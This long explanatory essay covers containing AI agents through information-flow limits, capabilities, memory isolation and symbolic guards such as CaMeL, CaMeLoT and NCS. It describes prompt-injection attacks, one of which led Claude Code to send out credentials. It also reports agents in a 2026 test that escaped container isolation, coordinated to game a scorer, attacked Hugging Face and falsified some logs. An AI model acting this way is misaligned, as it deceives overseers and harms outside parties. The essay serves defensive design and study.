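- The web reader can read pages about tax rules but holds no private data. The company's server fetches the pages from a fixed list, so the web reader can't hide data in its requests.
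- The sender can mail anyone but sees neither contracts nor web pages.

When the company's web reader, file reader and sender work separately, none of them can leak a contract. The company then connects them so that they can write useful letters. The web reader passes tax rules to the file reader and the sender, and the file reader passes contract details to the sender. If a stranger plants instructions in a web page, those instructions may cause the file reader to pass on the wrong contract, or the sender to mail a contract to the wrong address. Every permission check still succeeds, because each component does only what it is permitted to do.

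Removing a link may or may not help:

| Link removed | Can a contract leave the company? | Can the web page influence where it goes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Web reader to file reader | Yes | Yes, through the sender |
| Web reader to sender | Yes | Yes, through the file reader |
| File reader to sender | No | There is nothing to send |

Without the link from the file reader to the sender, no contract can leave, whatever the three models do. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) shows more generally that a system has most information-flow properties if its secret and public components are not connected. Removing the link also means that the company's letters can no longer quote a customer's contract.

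One cut is enough here because the design has few links. With n components there are n(n − 1) possible links, counting each direction separately, so three components have 6 and six components have 30. If all 30 exist, data can get from the file reader to the sender by 65 routes that don't pass through any component twice. The company would then have to cut at least five links to close them all.

Most agents are harder to contain than this example because a single model uses all the tools. The model receives the contract and the web page as part of the same text, and anything in that text can affect what it sends through the mail tool. The file tool and the mail tool have no direct link for the company to cut. The company can cut a link only after it divides the work among separate models, or separate runs of one model with separate inputs.

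### The confused deputy

The sender in this example is allowed to send mail, and a stranger who is not allowed to do so gets it to send the wrong letter. This problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there had given a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) permission to write files in a system folder, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

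The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, but could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy did not blame the user or the code, which had been correct when it was written. The engineers gave the compiler a way to switch between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two. Other fixes opened new security holes or broke legitimate programs, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

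Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to the billing file lacks a capability for it and so can't pass one to the compiler. Hardy also reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones, but he worked for a company that sold such a system, so this claim deserves some caution.

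The billing agent is a deputy for the company that runs it and the employee who gives it a job, but it can also end up acting for anyone whose text it reads. Capabilities would help, because when a customer writes in, the loop program could give the agent a reference to only that customer's records. The agent then couldn't open another customer's file, whatever the message contained.

Restricting an agent to the references it has been given helps less if it holds references to two customers' records at once. A programmer can write a compiler that always uses the right reference for each output, but a language model chooses between references based on all the text it has received, including text written by strangers. A symbolic module outside the model, such as an interpreter, therefore has to track which data came from whom. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity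 or inherit its user's permissions, and suspects the answer is a blend.

### Memory as a channel across time

Lampson wanted confined programs to be memoryless, and the same concern applies to components that share a memory. Even after the company cuts the link between its file reader and its sender, a contract can leak if the two share a set of notes. The file reader can write down the contract's terms on Monday, and the sender can read them on Friday. A map of the system therefore has to show memory as a component, with links from everything that writes to it and to everything that reads it at any point in the system's life.

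Memory can also preserve an outsider's instructions between sessions. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what its agents read persists this way, including saved memories, instruction files, the user's folders and the stored state of long-running agents. An instruction planted in any of these places loads again each time the agent starts.

Suppose one session in 1,000 picks up a harmful instruction. If the system has no memory between sessions, the company should expect one bad session in its first 1,000. If the instruction stays in the notes and works every time, and nobody removes it, the company should expect about 368.

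Wiping the notes after each job prevents this, but the agent then loses everything it has learned about the billing system. Giving each component its own notes is less drastic, and it means the sender never reads what the file reader wrote. Anthropic also expects more systems to need classifiers that check what an agent loads when it starts.

Developers have good reasons to keep some memory. The second agent system that Anthropic describes stores the record of each session outside the loop program, so that a new loop program can pick up the work after a crash. But the record also preserves anything a hostile web page put into it.

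### Output from one's own agents

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job. Developers can use one to keep text written by strangers away from the main agent. For example, the sub-agent reads a web page and returns a few structured facts, so the main agent never receives the page itself.

Anthropic warns that this arrangement can backfire if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than ordinary tool results because it came from "us". Anyone who can influence the sub-agent then has a more trusted route to the main agent. A summary of a hostile page may still contain the page's instructions.

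A safer rule is to trust an output no more than the least trusted input behind it. If applied strictly, this rule soon makes an agent useless, because reading one web page at the start of a job would make every later output untrusted. The company needs some way to restore trust, such as having an employee check the result or restricting the output to a format too narrow to contain an instruction. For example, a tax rate between 0 and 100 can't carry an instruction, though it may still be wrong.

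People also make the mistake of trusting whatever comes through a tool they have reviewed. A reviewer can check the code that connects an agent to a file store, but not the files that strangers will put there later. Investigating an attack can also spread the malicious instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, planted instructions got Claude Code to send out credentials. Anthropic's staff then posted the working instructions in the company's internal chat to discuss them, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the instructions up.

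### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to be isolated

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known failure of isolation between agents. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

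On 8 July, OpenAI began a set of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work without contact with the others. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. Agents found a way to exchange messages, and within hours more than 50 were doing so. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, getting out through a permitted service.

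METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. They also came to divide the work among themselves. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent.

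OpenAI had put each agent in its own container. This design was supposed to block all 1,438,800 possible one-way links among the 1,200 agents. But if every agent can write to and read from one shared service, 2,400 links are enough to connect every pair, one for writing and one for reading per agent. Such a service is a storage channel, so under Lampson's rule OpenAI needed either to confine it or to have reason to trust it. As METR understands it, nobody had designed this service to keep its users apart. OpenAI's setup lacked the isolation between simultaneous tests that Babcock and colleagues had asked for in 2016.

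The figures are somewhat uncertain because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published account, though METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where the text says so. In addition, a record is weak evidence of what a component did if that component can rewrite it, and the agents under study had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, all on a small scale.

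### General capability spread across many agents

If agents can achieve more together than alone, a container chosen by testing one agent at a time may be too weak. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

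Tomašev and colleagues start from the unevenness of AI systems, which can solve hard scientific problems and then fail at easy tasks. Agents also have different strengths because they have different tools and different programs around their models. An agent that can find and hire others can use their strengths as well as its own. In one example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by getting a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends. Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to encourage such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and common standards such as the Model Context Protocol make agents easier to connect. A better coordinating program could then suddenly make the whole network much more capable.

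The proposals in "Distributional AGI Safety" are for a large future network, not the agents of 2025. The paper acknowledges that if connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and the risk will come later. People may also do some of the work. The paper treats a network that relies on human experts as less remarkable, but still counts it as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals.

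Part of the case for expecting a network to become general before a single model is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks it completes half the time, was 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving at that pace, one of them may become general before any network does.

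The financial report is also weak support for a claim about generality. Four ordinary programs joined in a sequence can do something none of them does alone, but nobody would call the result a general intelligence. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that a group can be more capable than its members. But those agents ran on a few models and had similar tasks, so they gained more from their numbers and shared information than from complementary skills. All their work was also in one field.

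This could happen without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems their members can't, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of data. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of AI agents, takes the hypothesis seriously but acknowledges that its design has no way to detect these signs. The design monitors single agents and pairs of agents, and a larger cluster could form without any pair behaving oddly. The paper also does not model the possibility that uncertified agents might drive out certified ones if safety certification makes agents slower and more expensive.

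In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose containing the whole market in which agents trade. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and people would check outputs before they affected the real world. The paper describes boundaries ranging from impermeable to fully permeable. It treats an unplanned, fully permeable agent economy as the default. In that case, many agents take part in the human economy with no containment.

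Even if the hypothesis is wrong, testing the file reader, the web reader and the sender separately doesn't establish the limits of what they can do together. The company therefore has to test them connected as they will be in use.

### What separate components make possible

Joining components creates new ways to fail, but it also creates links that a company can control. If the file reader and the sender are separate, the connection between them is a message, and the loop program can refuse it, record it or restrict its form. A company that runs everything in one network cannot cut the connection between the contract the network has read and the letter it writes. Both depend on the same activations, thousands of numbers at every step, and nobody can list the ones that encode information from the contract.

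The company could recover some of what it lost by cutting the link if it restricted the form of the messages, which programmers call typing the link. For example, the file reader could be allowed to send only a customer number and a choice among four standard letters, and the loop program would look up the address and fill in the letter. With 5,000 customers there are 20,000 possible messages, so each carries at most 14.3 bits. A free-text message of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, can carry up to 16,000 bits. A hostile web page could still cause the wrong customer to get a reminder, but it couldn't get a contract mailed to a stranger.

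The links between components are also good places to keep records, provided the components cannot alter the records. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through programs that enforce limits on files and network access and can inspect each result before the model receives it. Anthropic prefers to inspect results as they arrive, even though this slows the agent. If a planted instruction gets through and the agent acts on it, the log will show only a successful, authorised request.

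These measures work only if the components share nothing else, such as a folder or an outside service, that would let a message bypass the link. They also make the agent less flexible, since four standard letters won't suit every customer. When a customer needs a personal reply, an employee can write it after reading the contract.

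## Constraining symbolic modules

The program that turns a customer number and a choice among four letters into a finished letter is a symbolic module. It acts as a guard, because the model can pick a letter but cannot write one. Other symbolic modules in the billing agent, such as the interpreter that runs whatever code the model produces, need a guard themselves. The company needs to find out what a symbolic module's rules allow and, if the module is used as a guard, whether those rules receive correct information.

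One module can both guard the model and need containment itself. The rule engine guards the model when it rejects an invoice with a negative total, but if the engine can also issue refunds by itself, the company has to contain it too.

### Where learned and symbolic parts meet

Neurosymbolic systems combine learned and symbolic components. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, sorted them into six classes by how the components work together, in a 2020 lecture later published as *The Third AI Summer*. How the components work together also determines where a container can check what passes between them.

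| How the parts work together | Example | Where a container can check |
|---|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A language model that translates text | The input and the output |
| A symbolic program calls a network for help | AlphaGo, whose search program gets promising moves from a network | Every answer from the network |
| A network turns raw data into symbols for a symbolic program | A network reads scanned invoices, and a rule engine checks the totals | The symbols that reach the rule engine |
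| A symbolic program produces examples from which a network learns | A network that learns from equations an algebra program has solved | The examples before training, then the input and the output |
| Developers build rules into a network's structure or training objective | Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical rules into numerical scores | The input and the output |
| A network calls a symbolic program while it works | An agent that runs code | Every call and every result |

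AlphaGo and the billing agent both have a checkpoint at every call, but they differ in which part controls the next step. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of Go keep AlphaGo from exploring illegal moves. AlphaGo's search program determines the next step, whatever the network outputs. In the billing agent, the loop program can block a call, but the model's next output determines what the agent tries after that.

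A container cannot check rules inside a neural network. Chiatti and colleagues describe the usual method, which replaces a strict rule with a score that training can improve. The trained network breaks the rule less often but can still break it. A stricter method adds a layer that gives zero probability to any output that violates a stated constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language.

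### Checking code before it runs

Explicit rules let a developer learn what a module can do before it runs. For example, software can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the Linux kernel, where a fault could crash the machine or expose its memory. Before each program runs, a verifier follows the possible paths through its code, tracks the values each variable could hold, and rejects the program unless every memory access stays within bounds and every path ends.

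The verifier can do this despite the halting problem because it is allowed to reject harmless programs. It also rejects any program that it has not finished checking after a million instructions. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite correct code to get it accepted. The verifier belongs to the trusted base, and researchers have found flaws in it that let unsafe programs through.

Some languages make part of this work unnecessary because every program in them halts. A language can guarantee this by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Programs can still take a long time to halt. Three nested loops of a million repetitions each take 10¹⁸ steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps a second.

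A step budget deals with slow programs in any language by stopping them after a set number of steps. But it may stop the billing agent's code partway through a job, when the code has corrected only 300 of 500 invoices. The Ethereum blockchain, which charges programs for each step, handles this by undoing all of a program's changes if its payment runs out. The company could undo changes to its database in the same way, but it couldn't undo mail that the program had already sent.

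Rule languages can have similar limits. In Datalog, a rule derives new facts from existing ones but can use only names that already appear in the data. With 5,000 customers, a relation between two customers allows at most 25 million facts, so the engine always finishes. The company can compute every conclusion that follows from its rules and tonight's data before it acts on any of them. It cannot do this for all possible data, and no general method can decide whether two sets of Datalog rules would always give the same answers.

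A typed interface restricts a module from outside, for instance by letting a rule engine return only "pass" or "flag". Moon and Varshney rely on the same idea when they verify an agent's action interface. Most rule bases are small, which makes them practical to inspect but also means that a cap on outgoing data hardly protects them from theft.

### What defeats these checks

A general-purpose interpreter poses the same problem as a shell, because its behaviour comes from the programs it receives. Reading the interpreter's code reveals little about what it will do, so the company has to check each program or rely on a sandbox. Developers can also create an interpreter by accident. For example, if they extend Datalog with unrestricted arithmetic, rules can generate new numbers forever, and the engine may never finish.

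Rules that the learned part writes at run time can go unreviewed. Suppose the company reviews its 200 billing rules in spring, and in October the model adds one that exempts a certain supplier from a second approval. The new rule is readable, but nobody has read it. An automatic verifier can check that the rule has the right form and that the engine will finish running, but not whether the supplier deserves the exemption.

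New rules can also combine badly with old ones. One rule might mark a supplier as trusted after three paid invoices, and another might pay trusted suppliers up to £5,000 without approval. A fraudster could then send three small invoices for real work, followed by a false one for £5,000.

If a module can modify itself, a developer's check covers only the version they examined. The container has to check every change before it takes effect, using a checker that the module cannot alter. It is simpler to load only rule files that an employee has digitally signed. The module can then propose changes but cannot adopt them, and the guarantee depends on who holds the signing key and how carefully they review the changes.

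### Shielding

A symbolic guard can be much simpler than the system it guards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, published in 2018 by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, describes a guard for systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. The developer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment responds to actions. A program treats this as a game that the learner loses if the rule is ever broken, and finds the states from which the learner can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The guard, called a shield, then permits only actions that keep the learner in those states. It can give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice.

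Suppose a learned controller fills a tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and once the valve moves, it has to stay in position for three seconds. If the controller opened the valve at 96 litres, the tank could reach 102 litres before the valve could close. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres.

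Schneider's monitors can only halt a program, and halting this controller at 100 litres with the valve open would cause the overflow. The shield avoids such states because it has a model of the tank. It works for any architecture, but it depends on that model being right. If the valve can really add 3 litres a second, opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 103.

The calculation also becomes impractical for complicated environments. An environment described by twenty quantities, each with ten possible levels, has 10²⁰ states. A developer has to simplify the environment first, and the proof covers only what the simplified model represents.

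### The Simplex design

Control engineers have a related method for using a controller that nobody can verify. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the verified controller when the system approaches the boundary of its safe envelope (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, *GURU*, 2026). The envelope must contain only states from which the simple controller can recover, and the switch must happen while recovery is still possible.

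Engineers have applied the design to aircraft and spacecraft. It lets them use a learned controller without proving anything about it, as long as the simple controller, the decision module and the sensors work. The two controllers should also differ in design. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy.

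An AI agent may have no suitable fallback. The company could write a script that restores the billing database from a backup and calls an employee. This would remove a thousand wrong invoices from the database, but it wouldn't recall any that the agent had already mailed. Simplex works best when danger builds up gradually and the system has a safe state to return to.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses a symbolic interpreter to guard a language-model agent. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads text from strangers. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a customer her latest invoice at the address in her last message. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the procedure, which in this case goes as follows:

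1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the customer's message.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It fetches the message and stores it in a variable.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an email address in a fixed format.
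4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Instructions in the message to mail the whole customer list to a stranger cannot add that step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading them. They might still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. To stop the invoice from going there, the company needs a policy, such as a rule that recipient addresses must come from the employee or the customer database. That policy would also block the legitimate request, since the customer's new address appears only in her message, so the employee would have to confirm it.

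#### How much work gets through

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks into which testers can plant malicious instructions. In the first version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper, CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks with its security guarantee. In a revision later in 2025, it solved 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

Other tests found a larger loss in completed tasks. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without any attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Their own extension, CaMeLoT, completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the model had written a program that did not do the task. These figures come from different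 models and policies, so they do not give a single estimate of the loss.

#### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies while the program runs, whereas CaMeLoT checks the entire program before it runs. Because the restricted Python excludes open-ended loops and other constructs that are hard to analyse, CaMeLoT can translate the program into a finite diagram of steps and branches. A model checker then searches the diagram for paths that break rules about the order of events. If it finds one, it returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject safe programs.

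Some rules require an agent to do something eventually, such as resolve an incident ticket it has opened or pass it on. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce these rules, but CaMeLoT can check a program before it starts and reject it if the required step is missing. CaMeLoT verifies that the program calls the tool for that step, but the tool may still fail.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in a form they could check in advance. The rest depend on facts that appear only at run time, so CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's own checks. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL's policies could not easily express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT adds protection but not how often an office would need it.

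CaMeLoT also partly addresses the problem of rules written at run time. A model can extract requirements from the user's request, but it must express them using ten fixed forms, such as "B only after A". Ordinary code rejects unknown tools and translates the chosen form into logic. The model cannot invent a new kind of rule, though it can still pick the wrong requirement.

#### Several CaMeL agents together

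CaMeL protects each agent separately, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that this protection can fail when one agent calls another. In the paper's demonstration, a database of job applicants' details contained a planted request to email the details to an outsider. A coordinating agent obtained the details from a database agent, summarised them, and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The coordinating agent had handled the planted text as untrusted data, but the text reached the notification agent's privileged model as part of a trusted instruction, and that model added the email to its program.

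The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with its tags, and the receiving agent's privileged model is never given the contents. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing program runs, but it cannot add a branch.

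Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models accounted for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of these defences, so its results provide no evidence about what the defences add. The researchers also switched off all policies on the data passed to tools, so the tests measure whether attackers could change the agents' programs, but not the protection or drawbacks of checking recipients or contents.

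On a separate benchmark of 112 tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the rate fell by 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and by a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL.

### When the guard receives the wrong symbols

A symbolic guard applies its rules to symbols, and in many designs a learned component produces those symbols. Suppose the company forbids payment reminders for disputed invoices. A rule engine cannot interpret customers' letters, so the model reads each letter and labels the invoice "disputed" or "undisputed". The engine applies the rule to that label.

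The chance of at least one labelling error grows with the number of labels, even if the engine applies every rule correctly. If the model mislabels 1% of invoices and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 labels is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Errors per step | At least one error in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
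| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Not every error is dangerous. If the model labels an undisputed invoice "disputed", the engine only withholds a reminder. If only one mislabelling in ten leads the engine to permit something it should refuse, the second row gives the chance of a harmful error. Errors may also cluster, for instance because one customer writes in an unusual style. Clustering makes an error-free night more likely but increases the number of errors on a bad night. An attacker can make the average error rate almost irrelevant by sending only letters that the model mislabels.

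A mistake early in a long task can also affect every later step. Chiatti and colleagues warn that reliability depends on which tool a model selects and how it uses the result, as well as on the tool itself.

CaMeL reduces this problem because its interpreter produces the most important symbols itself. The interpreter fetched the customer's message, so it can tag the text as coming from outside without a model's judgement. A container can also record recipients, amounts and step counts this way. Rules about these facts avoid errors of perception, but a rule about complaints still depends on a model to recognise whether a letter is one.

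Records of origin can be wrong if developers assign them too broadly. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar entry's description, which may come from the user or from a stranger who sent an invitation. A single tag for the whole calendar would be wrong for one or the other. CaMeLoT marks a value as untrusted when its origin is unclear before the run, which is safe but blocks more work. Correctly tagged data can still be false, such as a wrong price in a trusted database.

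### Giving learned and symbolic parts different authority

People who favour hybrid systems argue that symbolic parts make AI easier to control. Chiatti and colleagues hold that symbolic assurance methods will remain essential because neural networks are inherently limited in what they can guarantee. Their paper makes a design argument and reports no containment experiment of its own. Some 2026 systems provide more direct evidence because their learned components propose actions but something else makes the decision.

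#### Signed steps

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, called NCS, for office workflows. Before a job starts, an employee writes a template for each step, naming a tool and setting limits on its arguments. Each template contains a hash of the next one, which is a short code that changes if that next template changes. The employee signs the first hash together with the number of steps, which fixes the whole sequence. While the job runs, a symbolic controller releases one template at a time and refuses any tool call that does not fit it.

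To check fit, the controller compares some arguments character by character and others as collections in which order doesn't matter. A separate comparison counts duplicates, because a check that ignored repetition would treat two identical payments as one.

Weng and colleagues prove that a hijacked model has only a negligible chance of getting through an action that the released templates don't allow. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature or find two inputs with the same hash, that untrusted text stays outside the signed part, that the employee's key stays secret, and that the controller works correctly. It does not establish that the employee wrote good templates.

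In one experiment, an attack that adapted to the model led Llama3-8B to request the attacker's tool in 76% of cases, but the controller refused every request. In the AgentDojo tests, NCS reduced unauthorised actions to zero for three of four models. The fourth had a rate of 8.3%, all from a task that counted an attack as successful if the agent's text mentioned a certain hotel. NCS did not prevent this because it controls actions and does not filter text.

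Another test used 30 longer tasks from a simulated company. The agent followed planted instructions in six of them without a defence and in none with NCS. Thirty tasks are too few to show that the failure rate is low, since a defence that failed 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing them all. When there were no attacks, NCS reduced the number of tasks the agent fully completed from five to four, and the average share of checkpoints it passed from 32.8% to 26.9%.

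#### Rules and physics

GURU, from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, applies a similar division to engineering and spaceflight. Learned components propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and an established physics program or other validated method makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues write that an AI "must never decide what counts as safe". This is a design principle that their experiments mostly do not test.

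Their main test of the rules came from earlier work on meshes, the grids of small cells that engineers use to simulate air flowing around an aircraft. When the researchers removed the symbolic constraints, a measure of how well the meshes captured the layer of air next to the surface fell from 98% to 85% across 312 aircraft surfaces. Removing one of the learned components caused a larger drop of 23 points. The rules evidently improved the meshes, but the experiment did not measure how many dangerous actions they prevented.

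Grosvenor and colleagues state clearly which of GURU's safeguards exist. They have measured results for the checks in aircraft simulation and in tracking objects in space. For teams of simulated aircraft, the controller penalizes flying too close together, but no verified rule enforces a safe distance. The gate that would stop a dangerous command to a nuclear reactor, where the consequences are most serious, is only a design, with no measured results.

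#### A proof about the interpreter

*The LLMbda Calculus* provides the strongest evidence about the guard itself. It presents an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. The interpreter calls the language model, so the proofs cover every agent that runs on it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. The two successful attacks show that a proof about how data flows need not rule out every outcome that a benchmark counts as harm.

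#### What the readable part costs

These results support the claim that a symbolic part makes a system easier to contain if every outside action has to pass through it, the learned part cannot change its rules, and those rules refer to facts that the container records itself. This claim is narrower than the one usually made for hybrid systems. A planner that only advises a model, or a rule engine that works from the model's own labels, helps much less.

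Readable rules also need people to maintain them. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025), a review of systems that forecast when industrial machines will fail, reports that traditional rule-based systems are inaccurate, raise many false alarms and need constant expert supervision. Forecasting a failure is harder than checking a recipient against a list, so a guard with simple rules may do better. But a guard meant to cover subtler kinds of harm will need rules more like those in the maintenance systems.

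The guards also work best on jobs that somebody can describe in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude research and coding assistants from NCS because nobody can sign their steps beforehand. The company could sign the steps of an ordinary billing run, but an agent investigating why the run failed chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.
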